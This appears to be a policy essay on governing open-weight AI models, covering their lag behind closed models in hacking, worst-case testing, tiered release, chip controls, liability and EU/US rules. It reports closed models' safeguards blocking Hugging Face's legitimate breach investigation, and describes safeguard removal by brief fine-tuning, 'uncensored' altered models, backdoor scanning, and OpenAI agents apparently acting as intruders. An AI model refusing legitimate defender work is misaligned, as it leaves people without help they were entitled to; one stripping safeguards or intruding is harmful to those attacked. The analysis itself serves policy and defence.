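Defenders care most about how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

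Suppose a closed model released in January can exploit a kind of flaw that earlier models couldn't. Its developer can let only vetted security teams use that ability. If AISI's figures hold, a model that anyone can download will match it between May and August. Defenders have until then to find and repair such flaws, preferably using the closed model, and a company that updates its systems once a year will probably be too late.

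The lag also varies with the task. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models at developing attacks on the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. But Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block this work, so an attacker could use its full capability.

### Testing altered copies

OpenAI tested gpt-oss by training copies of it to be as dangerous as possible, which is the best example of how a developer can check a model before publishing it. The UK AI Security Institute calls this kind of worst-case testing a crucial step for open-weight releases. For agents, testers should also give the altered copies tools and a good scaffold, because attackers will use these too.

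The test prevents harm only if the developer holds back a model that fails it, and developers choose what counts as failing. OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this standard shifts with each release. If the rule allows each new open model to be 5% better at hacking than the best one already available, the tenth could be 63% better than the starting point without any developer breaking the rule.

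A fixed limit would avoid this drift. But once one developer has published a model above the limit, stopping another from publishing a similar one adds little safety and deprives honest users of a choice.

A developer can also skip the tests. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have tested their models privately, but outsiders can't tell.

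### Safeguards inside the weights

Filtering harmful material out of the training data resists later tampering better than defences added afterwards, and in the UK AI Security Institute's joint study it didn't significantly reduce the models' other abilities. But it is difficult across the whole web, because filters miss some dangerous pages and remove useful ones. Filtering would hinder an amateur seeking help with a biological weapon more than an expert who can supply the missing material.

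Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model's refusals hard to remove, so it would in principle protect against more kinds of misuse. But the UK AI Security Institute says a few dozen training examples can undo current methods within minutes, which is consistent with the poor results in TamperBench.

Another idea is to encrypt the weights so that only people with a key can modify the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) lists one such method, Deep-Lock, among several promising but early techniques. If it worked, the developer would decide who could fine-tune the model, and a company that wanted to adapt it freely would lose one of its main reasons for choosing open weights.

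### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* argues that developers should make each model only as open as tests show is safe. It describes four levels of access.

- **Open download** would remain appropriate for most models.
- **Verified download** would give the weights only to credentialed researchers. It is meant for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already vet applicants in this way.
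- **Sandboxed use** would let people experiment with a model without receiving its weights.
- **No release** would apply to a model that can't be released safely at all.

Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds to AI safety institutes and other experts. Suppose, for example, that the experts agree on one test for sorting models into tiers. Testers remove a model's safeguards, give it a good scaffold, and count how often it takes over a simulated company network without help. Anyone may download a model that succeeds in at most 5 of 100 runs.

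A laboratory's first model succeeds only twice, so the laboratory publishes the weights. This result is less certain than it looks, because a model with a true success rate of 5% would succeed two or fewer times about 12% of the time. More runs would reduce the uncertainty.

The laboratory's second model succeeds 20 times. Security researchers want to study it, so the laboratory considers giving the weights to 40 universities. If each university has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a year, there is a 33% chance of at least one leak, and one leak is enough to make the weights public. Meta gave researchers this kind of access to its first LLaMA model in early 2023, and somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later.

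The laboratory could choose sandboxed use instead. The universities would send their experiments to its machines, and a stolen password would work only until someone noticed and cancelled it. But the laboratory could refuse experiments that might embarrass it. The laboratory publishes nothing when its third model succeeds 70 times, even against well-defended networks.

A developer can also stage a release by offering a model on its own servers and watching how people use it before publishing the weights. The stages have to last long enough for the developer to learn something. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026).

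The tiers bind only developers that accept them. In 2025, Anthropic added protections to its closed model Opus 4 because it might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's updated open-weight R1 model outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to check.

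### Repositories and hosting companies

Most people get a released model from a repository such as Hugging Face. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Checking each for one minute would take one person about 17 working years, so repositories have to rely on automatic checks.

Protect AI's Guardian, a scanner that works with Hugging Face, looks for malicious code and hidden backdoors. *Beyond the Binary* reports that it has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of models. This protects an honest company from a malicious download, but it does not catch a model that somebody has altered to answer every harmful request, because the file is safe to open.

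Repositories could remove altered models that their makers advertise as "uncensored". That would stop some casual users, but the makers could rename the models or post them elsewhere. Better methods of tracing an altered model to its original would make renaming less useful. The UK AI Security Institute thinks that people could get around these methods with some effort, and that the main barrier is building them into the platforms.

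Hosting companies have more power than repositories, and a law could require them to check customers' identities, monitor for serious misuse and close accounts. The best evidence that such monitoring can work is Anthropic's detection of the espionage group that used Claude Code, although that case involved a closed model.

Monitoring by a single host would achieve little. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* observes that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and that competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A host that paid for monitoring would therefore have to charge more than its rivals, unless they all had to monitor too. Even then, customers could go to a host in another country or buy a machine to run the model themselves.

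### Checking who uses the chips

Cloud companies that rent out chips could check their customers too. The United States moved towards this on 16 November 2026 with rules on remote access to advanced chips. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes them as an attempt to limit China's ability to train AI models on US chips. Data centres must look more closely at who owns their customers, and the restrictions start at roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to Voice of America's Ukrainian service (2026).

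A threshold that high is meant for companies that train models, and running an agent takes far less computing power. Servers for large models commonly hold eight chips each, so a customer could rent 40 servers and stay below the threshold. A lower threshold would cover more criminals' agents, but also a great many ordinary businesses.

Gomes would put some of the checking into the chips themselves. One design, FlexHEG, seals a chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that verifies how people use it. The second processor could prove that a training run stayed below a certain size without revealing anything else about the model. Gomes suggests three rules to begin with:

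1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models run only on registered chips, which prevents unauthorised copies.
3. Chips check in with an authority at regular intervals, and lose some of their abilities if they miss a check.

These rules could expose a secret training project or prevent mass copying of a protected model. The evidence so far consists of designs and prototypes of the parts. Existing secure computing mostly runs on ordinary processors, but the graphics chips normally used for AI were on average 12 times faster in one study that Gomes cites. Chips without the new hardware would also stay in use for years.

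A bigger problem is that removing safeguards, by Gomes's own account, takes so little computing power that it would never be recorded under a rule about large training runs. The second rule has a similar gap, because people can use unregistered chips to run weights that are already public. Hardware checks are therefore better suited to governing the next generation of large models than to stopping a scammer with an altered copy of a current one.

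A government able to disable chips remotely could also abuse that power by using it against critics or companies it disliked. Gomes proposes requiring several parties to approve any such action, with public logs and rules that expire unless renewed. These conditions are sensible, but a government that controlled the chip makers might not follow them.

### Liability and identity checks

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives companies that supply models a reason to be careful. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But Gomes explains that it applies fully when a company includes an open-weight model in a commercial product, and that substantially modifying a product can make a company liable as its manufacturer. A business that removed a medical assistant's safeguards and then sold it could have to compensate an injured patient.

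Liability doesn't help against someone who gives away an altered model anonymously. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, and it has no track record yet. Strict liability could drive out small distributors that can't afford insurance. Gomes cites a proposal from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, to shield developers of lower-risk models, such as educational tools, from liability when others misuse them.

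Identity checks by banks and shops work whichever model an agent uses. They could stop a scammer's altered agent at the point of payment, unless it used a stolen identity or passed for a human customer. An honest person who runs an agent at home has no deployer to vouch for it, so limiting what unidentified agents can do would be fairer than refusing them outright.

### Hugging Face's investigation

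The best-known argument for open weights comes from the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. This required submitting large amounts of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

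Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems. Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a model and have it ready before they need one. It also says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted there, wanted AI companies to control who gets which abilities instead of refusing everyone. That is a good answer to the refusals if defenders get approval before an attack, but it doesn't solve the privacy problem, because a victim would still have to send evidence to another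 company. In July that company could have been OpenAI, whose agents turned out to be the intruders.

### Why restriction might backfire

Open weights also make users less dependent on a few suppliers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Businesses whose agents ran on these models abruptly lost access, whereas nobody can remotely withdraw a model that a business has already downloaded.

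Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, and Lawfare presents the release as the market's response. Z.ai must have been preparing it for more than a day, but the timing was very good advertising for the company.

Independence matters even more in poorer countries. Research cited by Gomes found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that advanced AI needs. A hospital elsewhere might be able to run a small open-weight model on its own server. Its only alternative is to send patients' records abroad. Sharma replies that free weights can create a new dependency, because the company that gives them away can sell related services. But the hospital could keep using the model if it stopped buying those services.

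Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. Many of the studies that exposed weak safeguards in open-weight models, including TamperBench, required access to the weights. Restricting that access would leave more of the testing to the developers.

Gomes argues that restricting open weights may reduce safety, which is the "paradox" in his title. If people can't get a model legally, some will use smuggled chips, foreign providers or private copies, and nobody will be able to monitor them. In support, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

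This evidence is suggestive but indirect. It shows that people evade limits on chips and chatbots, but not that withholding a model's weights leads to more harm, or how many people gave up when they lost easy access. The comparison with chips is also limited, because smugglers can move existing chips but can't supply a model whose weights never left its developer.

A narrower version of the argument is that badly drawn limits on open-weight models could hurt defenders, and an older attempt to control hacking software supports it. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added intrusion software to their control list. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes how researchers and companies objected that the controls hindered routine security work, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders.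 The United States declined to implement the controls as written, and the countries later narrowed them.

Both sides point out that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Opponents of restriction conclude that limits on existing models come too late, while supporters conclude that a developer has only one chance to make the right decision about releasing a model. These positions are compatible, since it makes sense to test the next model before publishing it even though it makes little sense to ban one that thousands of people already have.

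Some advocates of openness accept this. The Manhattan Institute wants leading US laboratories to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, but only after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, the laboratories would get protection from competition law when they cooperate on security.

### What EU and US policy says

The EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source AI are limited. Under Article 53, a developer of a general-purpose model can skip preparing technical documentation for regulators and giving information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, the developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

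This exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open.

A separate exemption in Article 2 covers open-source AI systems, including agents. It doesn't apply to high-risk or prohibited uses, or to systems with transparency duties. An open-source agent that screens job applicants would therefore still be high-risk, and the refund agent would still have to make clear to customers that it isn't human.

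Gomes identifies a gap in these rules. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and the European Commission's guidelines judge this mainly by the computing power used. Removing a model's refusals takes almost no computing power, so someone who makes a model dangerous this way may have fewer duties under the Act than its original developer.

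US policy on open weights is looser. In August 2026, the White House drew up a framework for testing powerful models before release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the framework covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that their developers take part voluntarily. Xinhua (2026) reports that open models could face review later if their abilities jumped.

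The lag is a reasonable defence of this exemption, because the government will usually have seen similar abilities in a closed model months earlier. But tests of a closed model can't show whether an open one has well-filtered training data, or what the open one can do after somebody alters it. Mistakes are also harder to correct once the weights are public, which is a reason to test open models more carefully.

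US policymakers seem more worried about where open models come from. A congressional report in November warned that US companies were becoming dependent on Chinese ones. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the report vague about specific security risks but praises its call for a stronger US alternative. A large part of the problem is that US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

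The Trump administration has considered making US companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. These companies would include Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials have so far not restricted the models themselves. Disclosure might embarrass Airbnb, but customers wouldn't learn from it whether the agent had narrow permissions or a spending limit.

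### Which measures are particular to open weights

Some safeguards apply to every agent, whether its model is open-weight or closed. They include identity checks by banks and websites, most laws about what an agent is used for, and the deployer's own controls, such as narrow credentials and spending limits. DoorDash, which uses a Chinese open-weight model for some tasks, told Congress that it treats the model's proposed actions as untrusted, a precaution that would be just as sensible with a closed model.

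The deployer of an open-weight model has extra work to do, such as checking its copy of the model and supplying its own filters. If the deployer rents the model from a host, the host can do some of this work, so it makes sense to give hosts duties like those of a closed-model developer.

Tiered release and duties on model repositories apply only to open weights, because closed-model developers don't distribute their models for download. Tests of altered copies are also most important for open weights, although a closed-model developer can use them to estimate the damage if someone stole its weights. Testing against a fixed limit deserves priority among these measures, because publishing a capable model can't be undone. The evidence for publishing one should be at least as good as the evidence an agent would need before deleting a database.
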